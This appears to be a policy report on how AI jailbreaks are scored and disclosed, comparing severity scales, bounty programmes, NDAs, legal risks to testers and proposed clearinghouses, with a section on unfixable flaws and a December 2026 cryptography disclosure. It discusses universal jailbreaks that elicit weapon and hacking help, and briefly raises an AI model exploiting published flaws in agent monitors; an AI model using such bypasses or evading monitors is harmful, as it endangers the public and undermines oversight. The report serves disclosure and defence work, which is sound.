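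The draft's wording also gives an easy technique known to a trusted reporter two conflicting scores: full marks because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero because the reporter is keeping it confidential. Full marks is surely the better answer, since one person's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding an easy jailbreak. In the Fable 5 case, researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, so Amazon's discretion alone would have been weak evidence that attackers didn't know how to do it.

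CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, avoids some of this by rating the availability of exploit code separately from the flaw's basic severity. Anthropic could similarly give one score for the first three axes and report discoverability separately. The first score wouldn't change when somebody published the jailbreak, so a finder could use it to decide whether to publish.

### Three other scales

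CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes. Universality is the range of requests that a jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting help is compared with what was already available. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

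A third scale, 0DIN's formula, gives a score out of 10. The three scales overlap less than you would expect from their purposes.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do attackers gain beyond other tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Not scored |
| How wide a range of requests does it unlock? | Breadth | Universality | 30% of the score |
| Does it work on long tasks by an agent? | No separate axis | Depth | Not scored |
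| How many vendors and models does it affect? | No separate axis | No separate axis | 40% of the score |
| Who can obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works on long tasks gives much more help to someone planning an attack. A rater using Anthropic's scale would have to reflect that in the other axes. UK AISI's testers needed far longer to make their Fable 5 jailbreak work on multi-step tasks than to get single answers.

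CNAS's diffusion axis also distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt, so a finder who describes only the general idea raises the severity less than one who posts the exact words. Anthropic's draft refers only to obtaining "the technique", so it is less clear how a rater should treat partial publication. However, CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity.

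When a jailbreak works on more models, its severity score can rise on 0DIN's scale and fall on Anthropic's. Suppose a jailbreak adapts to two of three harmful subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. 0DIN's formula gives it 5.05 if it works on one of ten models, from one of five vendors, and 8.4 if it works on all ten models from all five vendors. On Anthropic's scale, working on all ten could lower the score, because attackers who can get help from nine other models gain little from the tenth.

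Each result is defensible for its own purpose. A company that uses several vendors' models wants to know about a weakness they all share, while a developer deciding whether to withdraw its model wants to know what attackers would lose without it. For someone who finds a jailbreak, 0DIN's number better indicates how many developers to warn, and Anthropic's how much damage the prompt could do.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale follows the style of CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on its website. If all four used the same scale, a finder whose jailbreak affected several of their models could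 send each company the same assessment, and the public could compare the responses.

### Would two raters agree?

A severity scale is useful in a dispute only if people with different interests give similar scores. Anthropic's draft reports no test of this, though one would be fairly easy to run. Several experts could score the same jailbreaks independently, and the organisers could compare the results.

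The comparison would need some care, because most jailbreaks are minor and raters will often agree by chance. Suppose two raters each judge 100 jailbreaks and call 80 of them minor and 20 serious. If they sorted the jailbreaks at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agreed on 80%, that would look respectable. But a standard measure called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, gives

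κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance. Of the 20 jailbreaks that each rater called serious, they would have agreed on only ten. Those are the cases in which a government has to decide whether to act.

Anthropic's scoring stops if capability gain is zero, so disagreement about that axis has an especially large effect. If every axis again runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak might score 3 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability. A rater who gives it 1 for capability gain gets a total of 11 out of 16, while a rater who gives it 0 stops at once and calls it informational. A one-point difference on any other axis would change the total by only one point. Anthropic and the government also seem to have disagreed about capability gain in June, so a test of the scale should include plenty of jailbreaks near the boundary between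 0 and 1 on that axis.

0DIN avoids much of this by scoring answers automatically. For an answer about a biological weapon, for instance, its system looks for signs of the main stages of production and for numerical settings, and weights some signs more than others. An answer must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty. Two people who run the check on the same answer should get the same score. The score could still be wrong, because an answer can contain the expected terms and be useless in a laboratory. A fixed checklist also encourages the padding that earned high scores in Anthropic's first bounty.

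### Who should do the scoring?

Developers currently have the most influence over how severe a jailbreak is officially judged to be. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, so he has far better access than most people who find jailbreaks. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to findings but contest their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

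It makes sense to involve the developer in scoring a jailbreak's severity, because it can compare the jailbroken model with an unprotected version and search its logs for signs that anyone has used the technique. But a high score means urgent work for the developer at the least, and possibly a suspended product, so it has a reason to score its own jailbreaks too low. Users would reasonably want someone else to check the score.

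An industry body only partly solves this. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum compete with each other, so one might want a jailbreak of a rival's model to score high. But all of them would benefit from a scale on which most jailbreaks score low. Amazon helped draft Anthropic's scale, which is mildly reassuring because Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

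CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA judge the severity of the jailbreaks they reproduce and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. The response would depend on the severity, and could range from repairing the filter to checking users' identities or withdrawing the model. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

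CAISI has the expertise and doesn't sell models. The NSA is a more awkward choice, because it also breaks into computers and may sometimes prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret, as it has with software flaws. It is also unclear how the two agencies could authorise disclosure by a finder who had never reported anything to them. The government is also not a neutral judge of its own emergency orders, as the June dispute showed.

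Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials should be able to check more of its claims, but the public is still poorly placed to do so. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards of Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline until there were new ones. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its own assessment.

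Some of the checking doesn't require a new institution. A developer could publish its score on each axis, its reasons and the models it used for comparison, without revealing the prompt. Anthropic did part of this when it named eight models that could reproduce the exploit. Other experts could test that claim if they had the code. The finder could also publish a score for each axis, so readers could see where the two disagreed.

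A developer that gives a jailbreak a low score should also be readier to let the finder publish it. Project Zero's practice was to publish a software flaw immediately if the vendor declined to fix it, and similar reasoning applies to a jailbreak that the developer has rated CJS-0. If it gives attackers nothing new, the developer has little reason to ask the finder not to publish it. Knowing this would make developers more careful about giving zeros. One exception would be a prompt that seems likely to work on a more capable model due out soon.

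### Jailbreaks that have nothing to do with hacking

Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, and it would need substantial changes to cover biological or chemical weapons. Raters can measure capability gain in cybersecurity fairly directly by giving the same code to several models and seeing which ones find the flaw. They can't responsibly test a model's weapon instructions by following them, so they would have to rely on expert opinion or on experiments with harmless substitutes, and they would probably disagree more.

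It would also be harder to identify what attackers can already get elsewhere. Much of the relevant biology is in textbooks and journals, but a novice may still gain a great deal from a model that selects the right facts, puts them in order and explains why an attempt failed. A developer could argue that a jailbreak adds nothing because the facts are already public, and a rater who checked only whether each fact was public would miss this help.

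Ease of weaponization would also be a problem for biology. If the axis included the laboratory work needed to make a weapon, which is extensive even with good instructions, nearly every biological jailbreak would score low on it, even one that could contribute to a catastrophe. A scale for biology should probably measure only the effort of getting the answers, with the laboratory work assessed separately. Breadth would deserve more weight, because an attacker without expertise needs correct help at many steps.

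CNAS's axes don't refer to hacking, so they apply more easily to other subjects, and 0DIN already scores answers about biological weapons. But neither provides a way to compare a serious biological jailbreak with a serious cyber one. A government that received both at once couldn't tell from "high" ratings on two separate scales which to deal with first.

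## Where can a finder report a bypass, and what may they say afterwards?

Suppose a researcher finds a single prompt that makes Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta's model give hacking help and instructions for a nerve agent. The researcher would have to deal with each of the five developers separately. Anthropic would treat the hacking help quite differently from the nerve-agent instructions, and a contract with one company could make it risky to warn the others.

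Many smaller companies are harder to approach. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked at 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 had no channel for reporting any flaws. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Where policies stated a position, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks. This doesn't match the publicly reported incidents the researchers examined, most of which concerned the content models produced.

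### One prompt, five developers

The table gives each company's terms for jailbreaks. Several companies also pay for ordinary security flaws under separate programmes. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract to keep information secret.

| Channel | Who may report a jailbreak | Pay | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | The finder stays silent unless Anthropic consents, even after a repair |
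| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Anyone | None | The finder may tell other affected developers, and may publish after coordinating the timing |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $50,000 | The finder keeps prompts, answers, findings and messages secret |
| Google, feedback tools in its products | Any user | None | Google sends no acknowledgement |
| Meta | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | None | |
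| xAI, e-mail | Anyone | None listed | One serious report drew only an automated reply |

Anthropic's weapons bounty covers universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic offered $25,000 for jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. The cyber programme, which Anthropic opened after Fable 5 was suspended, does not require a non-disclosure agreement.

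Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains this difference better than severity does, because Anthropic urgently needed to show that it had a credible process for handling cyber jailbreaks. The timing is consistent with their explanation. Anthropic could reply that a careless account of a weapons jailbreak might include some of the instructions, and that fixing the filter later would not make them secret again. That would justify withholding the prompt and the answers, but it would hardly justify hiding the fact that a jailbreak once existed.

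A finder should also check that Anthropic intends to block the result. For example, its cyber classifiers aren't meant to cover game cheating or web scraping, and it doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, which it publishes.

Finders can report jailbreaks on other subjects to Anthropic by e-mail. The company's general *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, and its public security bounty both exclude jailbreaks, but Anthropic still invites reports of them, at a different address in each. In the bounty's rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing. It also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets itself no deadline for giving it.

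It is unclear whether that request applies to jailbreaks, since the same rules exclude them. If it does, the researcher might have to wait indefinitely. By contrast, Anthropic aims to publish the details of flaws in other people's software after 30 or 45 days. It also asks people to report a flaw separately to every AI company it affects, and promises never to restrict such reports.

At OpenAI, the nerve-agent half of the finding belongs in the biology bounty. OpenAI (2026) accepts applications all year, but only people it selects can take part. In the GPT-5.5 round, the NDA covered prompts, answers, findings and communications, so an entrant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a submission couldn't publish the correspondence for others to judge. An entrant with a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000 gives up the right to publish for $10,000 on average, and has a four-in-five chance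 of getting either nothing or a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, which it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). It rewards people who show, for instance, that text planted by an attacker can hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time. It also covers getting a model to reveal proprietary information about its reasoning. Jailbreaks are out of scope, so a researcher who gets a model to produce a recipe for a nerve agent has to apply to a private programme instead.

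Part of this has a reasonable explanation. OpenAI doesn't want to pay for jailbreaks that make a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find, and a public bounty would attract many of these. It will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. Unfortunately, a jailbreak of a learned filter often has no discrete fix.

Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as altering a victim's account. Bonuses can raise this to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's older abuse rules excluded harmful content that people generate in their own sessions, and the newer programme also excludes jailbreaks. Google wants people to report jailbreaks with the feedback tools inside its products, so that the reports include useful context such as which model the person was using, according to SecurityWeek.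 Google thinks jailbreaks need long-term work, which doesn't suit a bounty meant to reward reports of security and abuse problems quickly.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill out a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither tool lets the user describe the method, so our researcher could flag one answer about nerve agents but couldn't explain that the same prompt produces hundreds of others. Google may be right to doubt bounties, but it could set up an address for reporting serious jailbreaks without paying for the reports.

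Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. They cite the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose expert panel grades AI companies on safety. In the summer of 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, and xAI a D-. The grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they only loosely support a ranking of the companies' channels.

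xAI became SpaceXAI and now uses the name SpaceXSI on its security page. In a security notice that it marked as expiring in June 2026, xAI asked people to send jailbreaks to its safety team by e-mail. The same notice offered up to $20,000 for critical flaws in its products. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* lists a HackerOne programme and an address for product vulnerabilities, but gives no address for jailbreaks.

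Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025. The message included redacted screenshots of clear steps for building a massively destructive chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. One unanswered message doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general, or even that nobody read this one. But a company that receives such a message has good reason to reply, if only to ask whether the sender has told anyone else. Other finders have had similar trouble. Piao and colleagues recall an earlier team that told several companies about a flaw affecting their language software. The team received little response, and most of the companies left the flaw unfixed at the time.

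The order in which our researcher contacts the companies could therefore matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether someone who has signed a bounty's NDA may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. It would probably be safer to first warn the companies that require no NDA, and then read OpenAI's contract carefully before signing it. OpenAI might then refuse to pay for a finding that others already know.

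### What does the secrecy protect?

If an entrant posts a working weapons prompt before the developer has repaired its filter, anyone can use it and save the answers. A bounty increases this danger because the developer invites many strangers to look for such prompts and tells them when they have succeeded. Entrants also see the developer's test questions. If these became public, later entrants could prepare for them, and the developer would have to write new ones before it could trust the results again.

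Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers notify governments and any other developer whose models have the same flaw.

Of the five levels of detail, this would release the existence of the bypass, the affected models, and perhaps the class of technique. A general description of the technique might be harmless to Anthropic after it has retrained its filter but still help someone attack xAI, so the researcher should wait to describe it until the other affected developers have also had time to act.

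Secrecy also makes it harder to question how a company grades a submission. The company decides what counts as a successful jailbreak, often without publishing its criteria, and then applies them to its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and to let entrants appeal to an independent expert. A senior manager would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would count those decisions in published statistics.

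The count is the best part of this proposal, because it would let outsiders notice if a company regularly overruled its experts, without revealing anything about the jailbreaks. Publishing detailed criteria, though, would make it easier to learn how to earn points with long answers, which entrants in Anthropic's first bounty managed even without seeing the full scoring list. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the principles and a few worked examples while keeping the exact test answers private.

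The secrecy may also discourage good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an anonymous commenter who was interested in the GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris wonders why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay. We can't tell from a few comments how many capable people stay away. OpenAI could learn more by asking accepted applicants who don't sign why they didn't.

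### Can testing a model get someone into trouble?

The most likely penalty for testing a model is losing the account. Developers' terms of use generally forbid people to seek harmful outputs, and a classifier can't distinguish a researcher asking about nerve agents from anyone else asking about them. A company could also sue for breach of contract, though suing someone who had politely reported a jailbreak would bring it bad publicity.

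A safe harbour is supposed to remove these fears, but Anthropic's may not protect someone who submits a jailbreak, even at the company's express invitation. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and report vulnerabilities in accordance with its policy, and reserves the right to decide who has done so. The policy covers flaws in its website, for example, but excludes red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make its models misbehave.

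Even if the promise did apply, its conditions suit website flaws much better than jailbreaks. Researchers must not exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it exists. One harmful answer would prove that a narrow jailbreak works, but proving a universal one takes many, and Anthropic might reasonably want more than the researcher feels safe collecting. The promise also covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close the researcher's account.

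Criminal law is a more distant risk in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access the user has been given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded authorised access when he searched a licence-plate database for money. His purpose broke the rules, but his job gave him access to the database. Someone who types forbidden questions into their own chatbot account is in a somewhat similar position. The argument is much weaker for someone who uses a stolen account, gets round a ban, or reaches another customer's data.

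Since 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging people under this law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. But the policy doesn't prevent companies from suing under the same law, and testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice may not count as "security" research under the policy.

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor is meant to fill the second gap. It is a standard commitment that companies can adopt to protect people who study unexpected behaviour and other safety problems in AI systems, as well as conventional security flaws. It can protect a researcher only from companies that have adopted it, so someone whose prompt works on five companies' models might be protected from only two of those companies.

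US copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company could try to argue that its filter is such a measure. Researchers asked for an exemption to study generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office's reasoning was less alarming than the refusal. It attributed researchers' difficulties mainly to companies' terms and account bans, and found little evidence that section 1201 was the cause.

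In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and gives researchers no specific public-interest defence. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. This would help conventional security researchers a great deal, but it would help someone who jailbreaks a chatbot only if they needed a defence and the law defined a vulnerability broadly enough to cover what they did. A person using their own account could argue that they had permission to use the computer and had only asked it a forbidden question.

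British testers who jailbreak a model into producing weapons information can face a separate legal risk if they keep the output. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, it can be a crime to keep, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Research may well be a reasonable excuse, but the researcher would have to rely on it after the police were involved, and no AI company can waive a criminal law. Testers therefore have good reason to save as little of the output as possible, redact what goes into a report, and ask the developer how it wants to receive the rest.

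### Why a developer might not answer

A developer that receives a report also has legal worries. Suppose someone uses a jailbroken model to help make a weapon and injures people, who then sue the developer for negligence. They have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and an e-mail in which it confirmed the same jailbreak six months earlier would be very useful evidence.

Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits can deter developers from documenting the risks of their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this warning and suggest that the same fear may also deter a developer from acknowledging a jailbreak report. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused with advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew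 its support after a public backlash.

This shows that OpenAI was concerned about liability, but it doesn't connect that concern to any unanswered report. OpenAI at least runs a programme for receiving jailbreak reports. A small safety team, a neglected inbox, or a spam filter could also explain xAI's silence.

Ignoring reports is also a poor legal strategy. The finder has a dated copy of the message, so anyone injured could show that the company had received a warning and done nothing. Silence would mainly let the company argue that nobody competent had understood the warning. A company that asked a question, reproduced the jailbreak and repaired its filter would usually look more careful than one that never replied.

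A developer has the strongest incentive to stay silent about a flaw it can't repair, because confirming the flaw would create a record that the company knew of a danger and kept selling the product. Legislators could weaken this incentive by treating a prompt response to a report as evidence of reasonable care and by requiring developers to acknowledge serious reports.

### Telling everyone at once

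By 2024, Anthropic and several other AI companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for third parties to report vulnerabilities (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024). Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* described a pilot in which AI developers would tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them, but our researcher still has to contact five companies.

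*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more complete system. Finders would use a standard report form, developers would accept a wide range of flaws and offer safe harbour, and a coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw. The form would probably be the easiest part to adopt. If every report identified the model version, the behaviour and the steps to reproduce it, developers could compare reports, and the finder would have to write only one.

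In July 2026, academics at six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends AI flaw reports to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard it as a first step towards the clearinghouse they want. That clearinghouse would take jailbreak reports all year, grade them consistently, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also pay finders from a fund supplied by the companies.

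The arrangements differ most in who controls the embargo, the period in which the public can't learn about the flaw.

| Arrangement | Who sees the flaw | Who sets the embargo | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty with an NDA | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | CERT/CC and the developers it contacts | CERT/CC, normally 45 days | CERT/CC, or a finder who decides to publish |
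| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | The members, under their agreement | The members |
| Evaluation under AEF-1 | The evaluator and the developer | Their contract | Whoever the contract allows |
| Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | The clearinghouse, affected developers and relevant government bodies | The clearinghouse | It ends after a limited time |

The main advantage of reporting to CERT/CC is that the developer can't prevent publication by refusing to reply. However, CERT/CC can decline a report, and FLARE-AI can't force a developer to cooperate. A 45-day deadline for publication may also be unsuitable for a prompt that elicits nerve-agent instructions. CERT/CC's January 2025 note about the ChatGPT jailbreak suggests that a sensible way to apply the deadline is to name the affected model and the class of technique but leave out the most dangerous details.

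The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement for its member companies to share information about such problems. This could be much faster than waiting for a finder to contact each company. A company might be free to pass on a report that its finder can't discuss. For example, Anthropic's public security bounty reserves the right to share reports with third parties to get a flaw fixed. But finders have no part in the Forum's arrangement and may never learn whether a company used it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how often they share jailbreaks, which they could do without revealing anything useful to attackers.

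AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluators who work with a developer's cooperation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, wrote it to set minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, their access to models and the openness of their work. It could help an evaluator resist a contract that lets the developer veto publication, but only if competing evaluators also refuse such contracts. It does not help someone who finds a bypass and has no contract with the developer.

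The US executive order of 2 June 2026 also includes a clearinghouse. For finders to trust a government clearinghouse with jailbreaks, its rules have to settle whether intelligence agencies can see a working prompt, whether they can delay the warning to developers in order to use it, and who can overrule them. Otherwise, outsiders might not be able to tell how many jailbreaks the US government keeps to itself, as is already the case with software flaws. Foreign developers would have even more reason to ask these questions.

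Any central body also has to choose between waiting for the slowest developer and publishing before everyone is ready. Suppose each of five developers has an 80% chance of repairing its filter within 45 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five finish in time is only about 33%. Waiting for all of them lets the slowest developer set the date, but publishing on day 45 will usually expose at least one model that still has the flaw.

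Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of the five has a 2% chance of leaking the prompt during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. A leak from the clearinghouse would be worse than one from any single developer, because the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every company's models. It could reduce the danger by deleting prompts once developers had reproduced them, but it would then have more trouble checking whether a repair had lasted.

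The proposed clearinghouse would verify the identity of anyone who submits a jailbreak. This makes it harder for criminals to use the system to learn which of their prompts developers already know about, but it would probably drive away some pseudonymous finders who would have reported in good faith. The clearinghouse might accept anonymous reports without paying for them. It would also depend on money from the companies whose models are targeted by the jailbreaks it grades, so those companies shouldn't be able to cut its budget because they dislike a grade.

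Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long repairs take. Developers hold almost all the evidence about repair times. With those figures, a finder could at least estimate how long a particular company's users are likely to remain exposed after a private report.

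## What if the flaw cannot be fixed, or the one who exploits it is the AI itself?

Some flaws remain exploitable even when the developer responds quickly. Nobody can update a copy of an open-weight model on a stranger's computer, and fixes for some other flaws take years to install. Publishing a flaw in a system that monitors AI agents raises a different problem, because an AI model may read the publication and exploit the flaw.

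### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can use a jailbreak report to improve the next version, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. An embargo has no natural end in this case, because users of the old copies are no safer when a 45-day or 90-day deadline arrives than they were on the day of the report.

The test that compared publishing with reporting privately favours silence here. Publishing could win only by bringing a faster fix, and there is no fix. We can also estimate how much silence is worth. If other people find the jailbreak at a steady rate of *r* times a month, the average wait until the first of them finds it is 1/*r* months. Publishing on the first day gives up that wait, so with *h* as the monthly harm and *q* as the chance that attackers already know, the extra harm is:

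(1 − *q*) × *h* / *r*

If a jailbreak causes 10 units of harm a month once attackers know it, and there is a 10% chance they already do, publishing it adds 180 units of harm when others would find it an average of once every 20 months. It adds only 4.5 units when they would find it twice a month. The 180 falls to about 81 if attackers abandon the model after a year because a newer open model gives the same help without a jailbreak.

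For many open-weight models, though, *h* is close to zero. Anyone with a copy and some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing, and FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Publishing one more prompt against such a model therefore adds very little. Withholding a prompt matters more if it also works on well-guarded hosted models, as some of the strings that Zou and colleagues developed on open-weight models did.

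A warning is useful because some people can still act on it. A school that runs its homework tutor on an open-weight model can put a classifier in front of the model or switch to another one, and a company that hosts the model for customers can do the same. Transluce's policy lets it warn such hosts and give them and the developers more detail than it gives the public. Future developers can also learn which training methods leave gaps. This helps them most before they release a model's weights, because they can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

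Most of these people need to know that the bypass exists and which models it affects. The hosts and developers may also need to know the class of technique, but publishing it is riskier than it would be for a hosted model because old copies will stay vulnerable. A finder could share the class with them privately and check once a year whether the prompt still gives attackers anything they can't get elsewhere.

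### A flaw that takes years to repair

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to publish about a flaw that would be slow to fix. While testing unreleased models, each company had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. They published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The flaw wasn't a bypass of an AI safeguard, but the choice of how much detail to give was much the same.

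The problem lies in the mathematics, so patching one program can't remove it. Organisations have to replace the affected algorithms with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to do this in their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

They told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government made the first announcement, on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

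Both messages can be right, because adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. Suppose each message must stay secret for ten years, and the sender needs four years to replace the encryption. The last message sent under the old system must stay secret until 14 years from now, so the sender should hurry even if a practical attack is a decade away.

Anthropic had been much more open about its earlier cryptographic findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher.

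| Finding | What the public learned | Systems in use affected? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and weakened AES, July 2026 | The algorithms and the attacks | No |
| Lattice cryptography, the basis of the new standards, November 2026 | The research papers | No, according to outside cryptographers |
| Weaknesses announced in December 2026 | That they exist, and what to do | Yes, but the companies see no immediate threat to the public |

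This is a sensible pattern. The company published the details when nobody's security depended on the secret, and withheld them when it did.

### What can people do with half a warning?

The December announcement could be useful without naming an algorithm because the recommended action is the same whichever one is weak, as the security engineer Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The public wording doesn't make clear what the labs found, but organisations can act without knowing.

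A similar warning about jailbreaks would often be less useful. If somebody announces that one of the leading models has an unfixable universal jailbreak but doesn't name it, customers won't know which one to avoid. The finder would have to name the model or recommend a precaution that helps with all of them, such as limiting what an agent can do without human approval.

The announcement also led people to guess what had been discovered. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) compared the algorithms the NSA flagged with those it still tolerated. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less confident about what the list implied, since the NSA had already preferred the same alternatives in its 2025 guidance, and the list would probably have looked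 much the same without any new discovery.

Others added hints. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that it had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common system, was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one particular 256-bit curve was broken, in the cryptographic sense.

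If these guesses are right, withholding the names did little to stop a capable attacker from choosing where to look, though the methods are still secret and are probably much more valuable than the names. If the guesses are wrong, engineers may be hurrying to replace the wrong systems first. Hurst's objection also suggests that advisers can avoid revealing much by repeating existing guidance, because the choice of precautions then doesn't point to the flaw.

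The privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts were already urging calm on 3 December. It is too early to tell whether the announcement has made organisations migrate faster, or whether naming the algorithms would have made the migration more orderly.

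### What outsiders cannot check

We don't know whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness. If they found the same one only weeks apart, rediscovery is fast and a third laboratory may soon find it too. There may be more time if they found different weaknesses, or the same one many months apart. The companies are withholding the dates that would help outsiders judge this, though they point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research.

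Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the announcement some support, saying that the discovery was new and valid and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation isn't entirely independent. It also kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. That is consistent with the claim that there is no emergency, but hard to reconcile with the urgency of the American advice.

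NIST, the US standards agency, said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian notes that the statement seems to refer to Anthropic's published research on lattices, not to the secret findings. He understands that the experts who know about those findings have promised secrecy and could lose access if they spoke. He also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, a question only people with classified access can answer. He thinks the government's process for reviewing secret software flaws probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics.

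Telling the government first means telling an agency whose job includes breaking codes, and the public cannot find out how that affected the decision. None of this is evidence that the companies or agencies are misleading anyone.

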